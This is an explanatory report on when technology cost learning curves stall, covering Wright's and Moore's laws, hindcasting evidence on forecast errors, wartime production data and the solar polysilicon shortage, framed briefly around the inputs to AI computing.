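# When technology learning curves stall, and what this implies for the inputs to AI

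## What a learning curve is and what counts as a stall

A learning curve, or experience curve, is the relation between a product's unit cost and the total quantity of it ever made. For many manufactured goods, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Transistors, solar panels and wartime bombers all followed this pattern. Energy planners use learning curves to estimate how much of a new technology the world must build before it can undercut an old one. Engineers even apply them to machines that are not yet in serial production. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the textbook formula to estimate the cost of fusion plants.

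Other products stopped following their learning curves, or never had one. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly show no significant long-run decline in cost, according to *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017). Some technologies that did get cheaper later flattened, some paused and resumed, and a few became more expensive as builders gained experience. In this report, a stall means that the yearly rate of cost decline falls to near zero or below and stays there. In the second year of a price rise, nobody can be sure whether it is a stall or a pause.

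### Wright's law and Moore's law

The modern literature goes back to Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, and Wright's 1936 paper "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". Wright plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence: the tenth one built, the fiftieth, and so on. Cost fell steeply at first and then more gently, and on logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line. The evidence was thin by later standards. Mishina (1999), in *Learning by New Experiences*, points out that the sequence stopped short of 150 aeroplanes in one case and short of 40 in another. A straight line on two logarithmic scales is a power law:

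C = a·x^(−b)

Here C is the unit cost, x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and the constant b sets how steeply cost falls. Wright's law is the hypothesis that unit cost follows this formula, so it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Wright did not call his result a learning curve. His 1936 paper explained it by saying that workers become more proficient, fewer changes disrupt them, machine set-up time is spread over more units, and better tooling lets less skilled people do the work. Mishina observes that these are very nearly the reasons Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the benefits of dividing labour in a large workshop. These reasons could describe the effects of size as easily as those of experience. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, groups them into three explanations and finds only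 one that is unambiguously about an organisation learning. In 1968 the Boston Consulting Group went further than Wright, telling its clients that costs fall 20–30% with each doubling and that the decline "goes on in time without limit".

Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design and left out new designs, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) stresses. But analysts now apply the formula to whole industries whose designs change every few years. A curve for memory chips, for example, covers many different products, so it can flatten because the next design is late, even while every factory keeps improving.

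In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, instead tracked the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest. Packing more components onto a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but more complex circuits fail more often in manufacture. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that it was doubling every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975, and that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make. He drew his trend line through five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast.

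That forecast was mainly about component counts. Later researchers turned it into a statement about cost in general. Moore's law, generalised, is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, whatever factories produce:

C = a·e^(−mt)

Now a is the cost at the starting date, t is time in years and m is the yearly rate of decline. Moore's tenfold fall in cost over five years corresponds to m = 0.46, or a drop of about 37% a year.

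Which formula is right matters a great deal for policy. If Wright's law is causal, a government can bring a cost down sooner by paying for more production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes progress under the generalised Moore's law as inexorable and dependent on time, so extra orders would not bring the cost down any sooner.

### From exponents to learning rates

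Doubling x in Wright's formula multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, which is the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling of cumulative production, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). (Some authors quote what remains after the fall, the "progress ratio", so a progress ratio of 80% is a learning rate of 20%.)

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates b for 51 products and technologies from year-to-year changes in cost and cumulative production. The table below converts five of these exponents into learning rates. It also gives each technology's yearly rate of cost decline, m, and yearly growth rate of cumulative production, r. Both rates are continuous, so for photovoltaics (the cells in solar panels), an m of 0.121 means that cost fell about 11% a year, and an r of 0.318 means that cumulative production grew about 37%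 a year. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers.

| Technology | Years of data | b | Learning rate | m | r | m/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.849 | 44% | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.680 | 38% | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 |
| Photovoltaics | 41 | 0.380 | 23% | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 |
| Primary aluminium | 39 | 0.206 | 13% | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.24 |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 0.071 | 5% | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 |

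A spread this wide is normal. *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy*, a handbook published by the International Energy Agency in 2000, shows the distribution of learning rates in 108 cases from manufacturing firms. The average was 18%, but the cases ranged from a 44–45% fall in cost per doubling to a 7–8% rise.

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of technology. The IEA gives Danish wind turbines a learning rate of 4% when measured by the price per kilowatt of turbine capacity. Measured by the cost per kilowatt-hour of wind electricity, the rate is about 18%, because operators were also getting better at choosing sites, matching turbines to them and maintaining the machines. Someone who tracked only turbine prices could have reported a near-stall while wind electricity was getting cheaper quite fast.

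### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

The last column of the table is there because of an observation by Devendra Sahal, published in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, x = x₀·e^(rt), while cost falls exponentially, C = a·e^(−mt). Solving the production equation for time gives t = ln(x/x₀)/r. Putting that into the cost equation gives

C = a·(x/x₀)^(−m/r)

which is Wright's law with b = m/r. The derivation also runs backwards: if Wright's law holds and production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially in time at the rate m = b·r. This is Sahal's identity. As long as growth is steady the two laws describe the same data, and *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) accordingly treats them as not necessarily incompatible.

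For photovoltaics, the identity gives 0.121 / 0.318 = 0.38, which almost exactly matches the fitted value. The match is also close for transistors and DRAM. It is poor for wind turbines, where the identity gives 0.11 and the fitted value is 0.071. The likely reason is that the identity is exact only when growth is constant, and the year-to-year variation in the growth of cumulative wind production was nearly as large as the growth itself.

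Cumulative production usually grows steadily, partly because it is a sum over all past years, so a boom or slump in any one year barely changes it. Lafond and colleagues show that it follows a smoothed version of annual output, which rises in nearly a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale. That is why the two laws did about equally well in the hindcasting studies, which fit a rule to early data and test its predictions against later data already on record.

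A correlation between cost and cumulative production also proves little about cause, because lower prices attract buyers and so can increase production, as well as result from it. And the formula can be fitted to any cost and production data. In the same dataset, milk got about 2% cheaper a year while cumulative production grew 0.7% a year. The fitted exponent of 2.59 implies a learning rate of 83%, which is of no practical use because production takes about a century to double.

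War production helps separate the effect of experience from other causes of falling costs, because governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with price, and because output rose sharply and then collapsed. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, gathered American records from the Second World War, including 152 monthly series on labour productivity and unit costs for more than 500 military products. They attribute the fall in costs in roughly equal parts to experience and to a time trend unrelated to it. For example, output of a Ford armoured car peaked in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the hours of work per car kept falling, as expected if they depend on experience and not on the current rate of output. Mishina found the opposite at the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, where hours per aircraft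 rose again once production wound down. Lafond and colleagues report that this pattern does not hold generally in their wider data, though they also find that experience helped some products much more than others.

### Four kinds of stall

Wright's formula relates cost to cumulative production rather than time, so cost can flatten over time without any break in the curve. At a learning rate of 20% (b = 0.32), if cumulative production grows 35% a year, it doubles every 2.3 years and cost falls about 9% a year. If it grows 5% a year, doubling takes 14 years and cost falls about 1.6% a year. A chart of cost over time would show a stall, even though the same costs plotted against cumulative production would stay on the old straight line, with the points closer together.

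Slower growth in production can cause this kind of stall even if output doesn't fall. Suppose an industry has grown 35% a year for a long time and then holds its annual output steady. Each year's output adds a smaller share to the running total. With the same 20% learning rate, cost falls about 7% in the first year of steady output, 2.4% in the tenth and 1.4% in the twentieth. The growth rate can also have a large effect on forecasts. The IEA calculated in 2000 that solar modules would need about 200 gigawatts of cumulative production to compete with fossil fuels. They would reach that total around 2025 if production grew 15% a year, or around 2015 if it grew 30% a year.

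The wartime result weakens this conclusion. If experience explains only half of the decline in cost and a time trend explains the rest, then in the example above, a drop in growth from 35% to 5% would slow the yearly fall in cost from 9% to about 5.5%, which is well short of a stall.

In other cases the learning rate itself falls, and the line bends even on a chart against cumulative production. In a study for the RAND Corporation, *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, Asher (1956) asked whether a straight line described aircraft costs accurately. Goff (2024), in *understanding learning curves*, cites work on goods bought by the US Air Force in which a declining learning rate fits better than a constant one. Goff explains that a complex product has many parts, and those that improve quickly become a smaller share of the total cost, so the total comes to fall at nearly the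 rate of the slow ones. If a machine has two parts that cost the same at first, and one falls 30% per doubling and the other 5%, the whole machine gets 17.5% cheaper at the first doubling, 9.5% at the sixth and 6% at the eleventh. The extreme case is a cost floor, where part of the cost, such as fuel or raw material, does not fall with experience at all.

Improvements may also run out. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* models progress as random search through a fixed stock of possible methods. The better the current method, the less often a new trial beats it. The model is consistent with both the power law and an eventual end to cost reduction. But *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that the curve had steepened for five of the eight energy technologies it examined, which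 it partly links to government standards and incentives. This suggests that a learning rate that has fallen can rise again.

A scarce input can push the price up for a time even while production methods keep improving. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, noted that costs had risen in recent years, partly because materials had become more expensive, and that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. By the definition above, such an episode is a stall only if it lasts. It belongs on the list because it looks like the other kinds while it is happening.

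Costs can also rise for lasting reasons, and nuclear reactors are the standard example. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, describe cases of "negative learning", in which reactors became more expensive as more were built, though they add that South Korea's record suggests successful local learning is possible. Goff reasonably objects to the term. Building more of something is not a plausible cause of its becoming more expensive, so a negative learning rate more likely reflects some other factor that the formula omits. A forecaster then has to find that factor, because the exponent alone doesn't show whether the rise will continue.

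### Cost, price and speed of supply

Wright's law describes what a product costs to make, but most of the data are prices that buyers paid. Lafond and colleagues use prices for many of their technologies because firms seldom publish their costs, and they warn that this biases the result whenever prices and costs change at different rates. A producer may sell below cost to win a market, or keep the price up while costs fall and then cut it when rivals appear. In a shortage, the price can double with no change in the cost of production. A stall in prices is therefore weak evidence of a stall in technology until someone has checked the sellers' margins.

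Labour hours and price can diverge widely even with a single buyer and a single plant, as they did for the B-17. According to Mishina, the first five production aircraft, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316, a fall of 89%. The price the government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the first production model to $144,824 for the last. Materials made up most of an aeroplane's total cost, and Boeing had improved the aircraft considerably in the meantime.

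Cost curves don't show how long it takes to expand production, which in the same programme took years. The War Department ordered 512 of the bombers in July 1940, and the first five arrived fourteen months later. Monthly output reached 100 in July 1942, 200 in May 1943 and a peak of 362 in March 1944. The plant could not have supplied 300 bombers a month in the summer of 1942, even though each one took less work than the last. An input's lead time is the delay between ordering it and being able to use it. An input is a bottleneck when its limited supply limits output while the other inputs are available. It can get cheaper every year and still be a bottleneck if demand grows faster than anyone can build the factories, train the workers or obtain the permits.

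Training and running AI models takes four main inputs: processor chips, memory, electric power and data. Memory includes ordinary DRAM and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. Data is the text, images and other material used in training. Processor chips, memory and power together determine compute, the amount of calculation available for AI. Any of the four inputs can stall in cost, speed of supply, or both.

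## How well the forecasting laws predicted unseen costs

Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law both fit past costs well, but a law that fits past data closely can still forecast badly. Hindcasting tests the forecasts by fitting each law to earlier data and comparing its predictions with later costs. It also shows how far costs usually deviate from their trend, which is needed to distinguish a stall from ordinary variation.

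### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared six forecasting laws from the earlier literature, using yearly data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. They took every series they could find that ran for at least ten years without a gap, covered both production and cost (or price), and used the same functional unit throughout. The longest ran for 39 years.

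| Rule | What unit cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright's law |
| Moore's law, generalised | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worst at long horizons |
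| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, erratic errors; left out of the ranking |

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues picked a starting year, fitted every forecasting law to the earlier data only, and forecast the cost in each later year on record. They then repeated this for each successive starting year. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and actual cost, so predicting twice the actual cost is as bad as predicting half of it.

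A simple average of the scores would be misleading, because longer-range forecasts have larger errors and forecasts for the same product share many of their errors. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error grows in a roughly straight line with the forecasting horizon, by about 0.025 a year. They therefore compared the rules by where this line starts, which reflects short-range accuracy, and by its slope.

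Goddard's rule, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale, had significantly larger errors at the shortest forecast horizons than all the others. Errors from the rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen grew significantly faster with the forecast horizon than those from Wright's law. Errors from the generalised Moore's law also grew faster than those from Wright's law, but the difference was only borderline significant. The rule proposed by the economist William Nordhaus fitted past data well but failed on new data, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Both rules that combined two explanatory variables did badly at long range. Cumulative production, annual production and time all tend to rise together, so a short series isn't enough to work out how much each contributes, and a rule that estimates their effects separately ends up fitting noise.

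Forecast accuracy differed about ten times more between technologies than between rules. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. To predict a particular product's price, it is therefore more useful to know how volatile that price has been than whether Wright's or Moore's law is more accurate. Nagy and colleagues used their pooled errors to put a range on their forecasts, such as 3 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for household solar electricity in 2020.

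Goddard's rule did poorly at first, which suggests that experience affects costs in addition to the current scale of output. But its forecasts were only modestly worse, and few technologies in the database ever had a large fall in annual production. Only such a fall would clearly separate the effects of experience and scale.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through all the past data and forecast along that line. If the latest price happened to lie above it, their forecast for the next year dropped straight back to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest observed cost instead. They assumed that the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

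y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. This model is a random walk with drift. A shock that raises the cost in one year also raises the expected cost in every later year, because the model has no tendency to return to the earlier trend.

With this model, Farmer and Lafond could calculate how large forecast errors ought to be. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes (m is now a count of years, not the rate of decline in the earlier formulas) and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

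K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first part, K²τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds one, with variance K². The second part, K²τ²/m, comes from misjudging the trend. An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its square by τ². The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that, the misjudged trend contributes more error than the new shocks. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the sum of the two parts by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This increases the sum by about 5% when m = 40 and doubles it when m = 5.

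For photovoltaics, Lafond and colleagues estimate K = 0.153 from 41 years of prices, which give m = 40 yearly changes. For a ten-year forecast, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/40 = 12.5. Multiplying by K² gives 0.29, whose square root is 0.54, and e^0.54 is about 1.7. A one-standard-deviation error is therefore a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. At the historical trend, the price after ten years would be 30% of today's, with a one-standard-deviation range of 17% to 51%. With only five past changes, the factor would be 2.3 even before the correction for K. For DRAM, with K = 0.383, the factor for a ten-year forecast is nearly four.

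DRAM is typical of fast-improving technologies in this respect. Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of cost decline, so it rises almost in proportion to the rate of progress. They suggest that this could reflect a trade-off between risk and return in technological investment, or that faster improvement could amplify fluctuations, but they have no firm evidence for either explanation.

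Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes to maximize the number of forecasts, and made 6,391, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond account for the excess by letting shocks persist, so that a year of unusually slow progress tends to precede another. But to match the observed errors, they needed much more persistence (a coefficient of 0.63) than they measured on average in the individual series (0.25). The extra persistence may be compensating for something else missing from the model, such as occasional changes in the trend. Doubling the squared error raises the ten-year factor for photovoltaics from 1.7 to about 2.1.

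Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were too high about as often as they were too low. Beyond 11 years, actual progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though few data series were long enough to test this.

Forecasters can also use a formula for errors to estimate the probability of different future costs. Using solar module prices up to 2013 and allowing for persistent shocks, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

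### Future production, known in advance

Forecasting a cost with the generalised Moore's law requires only a date. Wright's law also requires an estimate of cumulative production, the total the industry will have produced by then. Lafond and colleagues used the true future production figures in all their hindcasts, which covered 51 technologies. Nagy and colleagues likewise scored Wright's law on the cost at a given cumulative production, and noted that a real forecast would also require predicting production.

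Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better. When one law overshot, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Sahal's identity explains why the results were so close. Lafond and colleagues add that Wright's law does better when cumulative production has grown irregularly, because this makes it easier to measure how cost responds to experience, but the growth is seldom irregular enough to help much.

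In practice, errors in forecasting production could easily outweigh that small lead. Suppose a forecaster in the photovoltaics example expects cumulative production to keep growing at its historical rate of 0.318 a year, but it grows at half that rate. With an exponent of 0.38, the cost after ten years would be about 1.8 times the forecast, even if Wright's law held perfectly. This error alone is as large as the one-standard-deviation error calculated above.

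Production forecasts are themselves very uncertain. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) used data on 120 mature technologies to test whether growth follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Its validated method gives a median forecast of about 85 petawatt-hours of solar electricity a year in 2050, with a 90% interval of 18 to 290, a sixteenfold range. Yearly solar output depends on how many panels are installed, which roughly tracks cumulative production. With an exponent of 0.38, panels would cost nearly three times as much if output were at the bottom of that range as they would if it were at the top.

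*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) used hindcasts to check up to 72 projections for each of eight technologies in 39 countries, and also found no single best variant.

### Models and experts

The usual alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law to make forecasts as if from various past years, then checked these and experts' forecasts against the costs observed in 2019. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it. For 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which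 is hard to justify given the experts' record.

Nearly all the forecasts, from both models and experts, were too pessimistic. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) describes the same problem in many published projections, above all for solar power and batteries. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias at long horizons, so a forecaster shouldn't apply a standard correction in either direction. The sample is also small, with only six technologies, and their costs moved together. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, includes a warning from one of the study's authors about this correlation and the particular period covered.

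Experts have also been too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Specialists may forecast better when asked about a technology's design instead of its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much they must be customised for each project, and matched the answers to the learning rates of comparable technologies. When they checked the method against the actual costs of onshore wind, photovoltaics and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with the observed ones by 83–100%. This is encouraging for technologies too new to have a cost history, but a wide range overlaps easily, and all three test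 cases are well-known renewable technologies.

### What the samples leave out

All the large hindcasting studies draw on much the same database, which researchers compiled mainly from published experience curves. People rarely publish such a curve for a product that shows no sign of learning. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a probable "strong sample bias" and suspect that it produced the traditional figure of 20% per doubling. Nagy and colleagues also required ten years of data, which excluded products that disappeared within a few years.

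The sample is also skewed towards chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test. Only four are computer hardware (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes). Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so those series end before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

Farmer and Lafond then deliberately dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, American maize, Brazilian ethanol, onshore gas pipelines, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. Lafond and colleagues began with the remaining 53, so their study also leaves out those 13.

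The filter is a serious problem for studying stalls because it uses the whole series. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies would pass. A product whose price fell for ten years and then levelled off or rose might fail the test, which would remove the worst forecasts from the results.

Farmer and Lafond defend their filter by saying that they meant to study improving technologies, and that several clear breaks in trend remain in their data and contribute to the measured errors. They also repeated the analysis many times with a random half of the technologies and got the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on a few odd series. But this check can't detect a bias that the whole collection shares. Results from Nagy and colleagues, who used no such filter, provide a better defence. Refined cane sugar, one of the 13 products Farmer and Lafond rejected,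 was among the easiest to forecast in Nagy's study. A product whose price has never had a trend is easy to forecast, so the filter removed some easy cases as well as hard ones. Nobody has worked out the net effect, but the published error rates probably understate the risk for a technology that might be about to stall.

### Experience or the passage of time

A rule can forecast costs well without describing what causes them to change. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2014) mainly objects that energy and climate models use the learning rate as if it measured how much extra production would lower costs. He argues that nobody can reliably separate learning from other technological change with ordinary data, and that the usual estimate of learning is generally too high.

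The argument needs only two equations, which Lafond and colleagues set out in their wartime study. Let cost depend on both experience and time:

C = C₀·x^(−b)·e^(−gt)

Here g is the yearly rate at which cost would fall without any new experience. Let demand grow at a rate d for outside reasons, and let it also respond to price, so that a 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. Under steady growth, a researcher who plots cost against cumulative production and ignores time will not find b. The fitted exponent will be

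(g + b·d) / (g·ε + d)

This equals b only if g is zero. Otherwise it is too large whenever b·ε is less than 1.

Suppose the true exponent is 0.2, a learning rate of 13%. Cost also falls 3% a year by itself, demand grows 10% a year, and ε is 1. Cumulative production then grows at 0.1625 a year and cost falls at 0.0625 a year. Dividing the second rate by the first, the researcher gets an exponent of 0.385 and reports a learning rate of 23%. This is too high because lower prices increased sales, and the researcher attributed savings to the resulting production that it didn't cause.

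The inflated exponent still gives the right forecast while growth stays steady, so hindcasts won't reveal the mistake until growth changes. If cumulative production slows to 5% a year, the fitted curve predicts that cost will fall 1.9% a year, while the true rate is 4%. A government that pays for extra production will also get a smaller cost reduction than the curve predicts, because each doubling cuts cost by 13%, not 23%.

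Lafond and colleagues describe a simulation by Thompson in which costs depended only on time and random disturbances, and buyers responded to price. Experience had no effect on costs, but the standard regression still estimated one.

The wartime study largely avoids both difficulties because military orders depended little on price and output did not grow steadily. Lafond and colleagues estimated the effects of experience and time separately in three sets of records. The learning rates in the table below come from their estimated exponents, after allowing for a time trend.

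| Records | Series | Learning rate | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of individual military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

The wartime data are the best evidence that production brings costs down, and the split between experience and the time trend is still roughly equal in the version published in 2022 by Lafond and colleagues. The estimate for labour hours is the most secure, although most of those series are for aircraft. The unit-cost data have only two observations per product, one early in the war and one late. In the contract data, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the time trend is included, and it disappears when each branch has its own trend. The results also depend on each industry's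 prewar output, which Lafond and colleagues often had to guess. They found that less favourable but still plausible guesses could raise the time trend's share to about 70%.

It is also unclear what the time trend represents. In the labour data, it is a fall of about 23% a year, much faster than most peacetime industries achieve from all causes. It presumably includes wartime research, new machinery and better organisation, some of which the orders paid for. If so, demand contributed more to the fall than the experience term alone indicates. But wartime factories mostly built fixed designs in large numbers, so the result may not apply to products that manufacturers redesign every few years.

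Another objection to Wright's law is that technologies can improve with hardly any production. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who documented large improvements before commercial production had begun. This weakens the law as a complete explanation, since cumulative production can't drive progress in a product that nobody is yet making in quantity. The finding is less relevant to mature industries. In related work, Magee and colleagues found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially, though they measured experience by yearly patents, which are a poor substitute for units produced. Together with the wartime records, these findings favour a mixed account, in which experience speeds up a decline in costs that research and progress elsewhere would partly bring about anyway.

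### When the trend itself changes

In the random-walk model, a technology's average rate of progress never changes. Farmer and Lafond tested this assumption indirectly by varying how much history they used to make forecasts. Errors shrank as the record lengthened from four yearly changes to 16, by about as much as a constant trend would imply. If trends changed often, forecasts from short records would have done better, because they would have relied less on outdated data. The result suggests that trends don't break often or sharply enough to make extrapolation useless. But the longer tests could include only technologies with long records, and we can learn little from an average over many products about the few whose trends do break.

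Recent work looks more closely at breaks in cost trends but doesn't quite test whether a forecaster could have caught one in time. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of the cost of launching payloads into orbit, applies a statistical test for a change in trend, finds that learning has been faster since about 2010, and uses that result to choose which years to extrapolate from. This is sensible, but we won't know how much it improves accuracy until someone uses the same procedure to hindcast the costs of other technologies.

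How a forecaster applies a learning rate can matter as much as its value. Atouife and Jenkins studied electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, and found that forecasts differed substantially at the same learning rate because forecasters made different assumptions about whether experience with one design or in one region lowers costs in others. The error formula doesn't cover this uncertainty. There is also no clearly better technique yet. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and concluded that there isn't yet enough evidence to call newer hybrids with machine learning superior.

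The error formula gives an estimate of how long a stall would take to stand out from ordinary forecast error. Suppose the price of photovoltaics stopped falling. After five years it would be about 80% above the forecast, but still within two standard deviations of it. It would pass that limit after eight years, at 2.6 times the forecast. If squared errors are twice as large as the simple formula implies, as they were in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, passing the limit would take about 19 years. Because prices alone reveal a stall so slowly, a forecaster who wants an earlier answer has to look at what is causing the change.

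## Solar panels: a price rise that ended

After falling for almost three decades, solar panel prices stopped declining in the mid-2000s because the industry had run short of its main raw material.

### The silicon shortage

Manufacturers make most solar cells from polysilicon, a highly purified silicon that they turn into ingots and slice into thin wafers. Chipmakers use the same material. Until 1998 the solar industry relied entirely on their scrap, according to *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025), a price history from the market research firm Bernreuter Research.

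In January 2004 Germany raised the guaranteed price for solar electricity. New installations that year more than quadrupled in Germany and grew 90% worldwide, while demand for semiconductor wafers rose 23%. Polysilicon makers were slow to respond. They had built too many plants before the semiconductor downturn of 1998, so this time they wanted long-term contracts with part of the money in advance. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis* explains that solar companies saw little reason to sign because they could still buy cheaply on the spot market. The first contracts came in 2005, and expanding a plant then took another 18 to 24 months.

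| Year | Average spot price of polysilicon ($/kg) | Growth in new solar installations |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 45 | 90% |
| 2005 | 115 | 35% |
| 2006 | 250 | 19% |
| 2007 | 330 | 62% |
| 2008 | 360 | 116% |
| 2009 | 80 | 25% |
| 2010 | 60 | 158% |

The spot price of silicon peaked at $475 per kilogram in March 2008, 17 times the 2003 average of $28. Module prices rose far less. In 2003, modules sold wholesale for $3.10 per watt of capacity, and the 14 grams of silicon used per watt made up about an eighth of that. In 2004, the module price rose 8%, to $3.35 per watt. At the average spot price of 2008, even 10 grams of silicon would have cost $3.60, more than the 2004 price of a watt of finished module. But manufacturers bought most of their silicon under contract, and MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008) put silicon's share of a panel's cost at no more than a third.

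Manufacturers also cut thinner wafers, which reduced silicon use from 13 to 10 grams per watt in 2005. In 2007 they bought 60% more scrap silicon from chipmakers, and output of thin-film modules, which need no crystalline silicon, more than doubled. As a result, annual installations in 2008 were nearly 11 times those of 2003. Slow growth in production therefore can't explain the pause in module price declines, because the industry was gaining experience quickly.

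New plants began delivering polysilicon in 2008. In April, a month after the peak, the Chinese manufacturer Trina Solar cancelled its planned 10,000-tonne plant because silicon had become easier to buy. Demand then weakened. The financial crisis reduced funding for solar farms, and Spain, where developers had installed 2,500 megawatts that year, capped subsidised projects at 500 megawatts a year. The price of polysilicon fell from about $375 in August to $165 in December, and to between $55 and $60 in the second half of 2009.

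Module prices fell by more than 30% in 2009, but the decline began slowly. The average American retail price fell only from $4.85 per watt in December to $4.78 in March, according to Inside Climate News' *Polysilicon Price Plunge Provides a Ray of Hope for Solar Industry*. When the shortage ended, some of the substitutes disappeared too. Bécancour Silicon, a Canadian company that made a cheaper, less pure material, sold two tonnes in the last quarter of 2009 and stopped production.

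Analysts had predicted the fall but not its speed. In 2008 the research firm iSuppli expected polysilicon supply to double the next year while demand grew 34%, as Boughton reported. It forecast a spot price as low as $200 in 2009, and later $100, according to PV Tech's *Polysilicon pricing to begin ‘precipitous plunge’ in 2009, says iSuppli report*. The average price in 2009 was $80.

A second shortage raised the spot price from $6.75 in June 2020 to $39 in August 2022. By the end of 2023, it had fallen nearly to its earlier low.

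### The old line or only the old slope

After a pause, a price can return to its earlier trend line, or it can resume falling at the earlier rate from a higher level, which leaves it permanently above the old trend. Nagy and colleagues assume the first case in their forecasts, and Farmer and Lafond assume the second.

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates the cost of making a module before and after the shortage. In 2015 dollars, the cost per watt was $29.07 in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. It fell 8.9% a year up to 2001 and 11.4% a year afterwards. If the earlier rate had continued, the cost in 2012 would have been $1.46. If costs had stood still from 2003 to 2008 and then resumed falling at 8.9% a year, it would have been $2.33. The actual cost was below both, so by 2012 costs had more than caught up with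 their earlier trend.

Three dates are few for fitting a trend, and a glut made silicon unusually cheap in 2012. But silicon accounted for only $0.14 of the $1.08 cost, so doubling its price would still leave the cost well below the old line.

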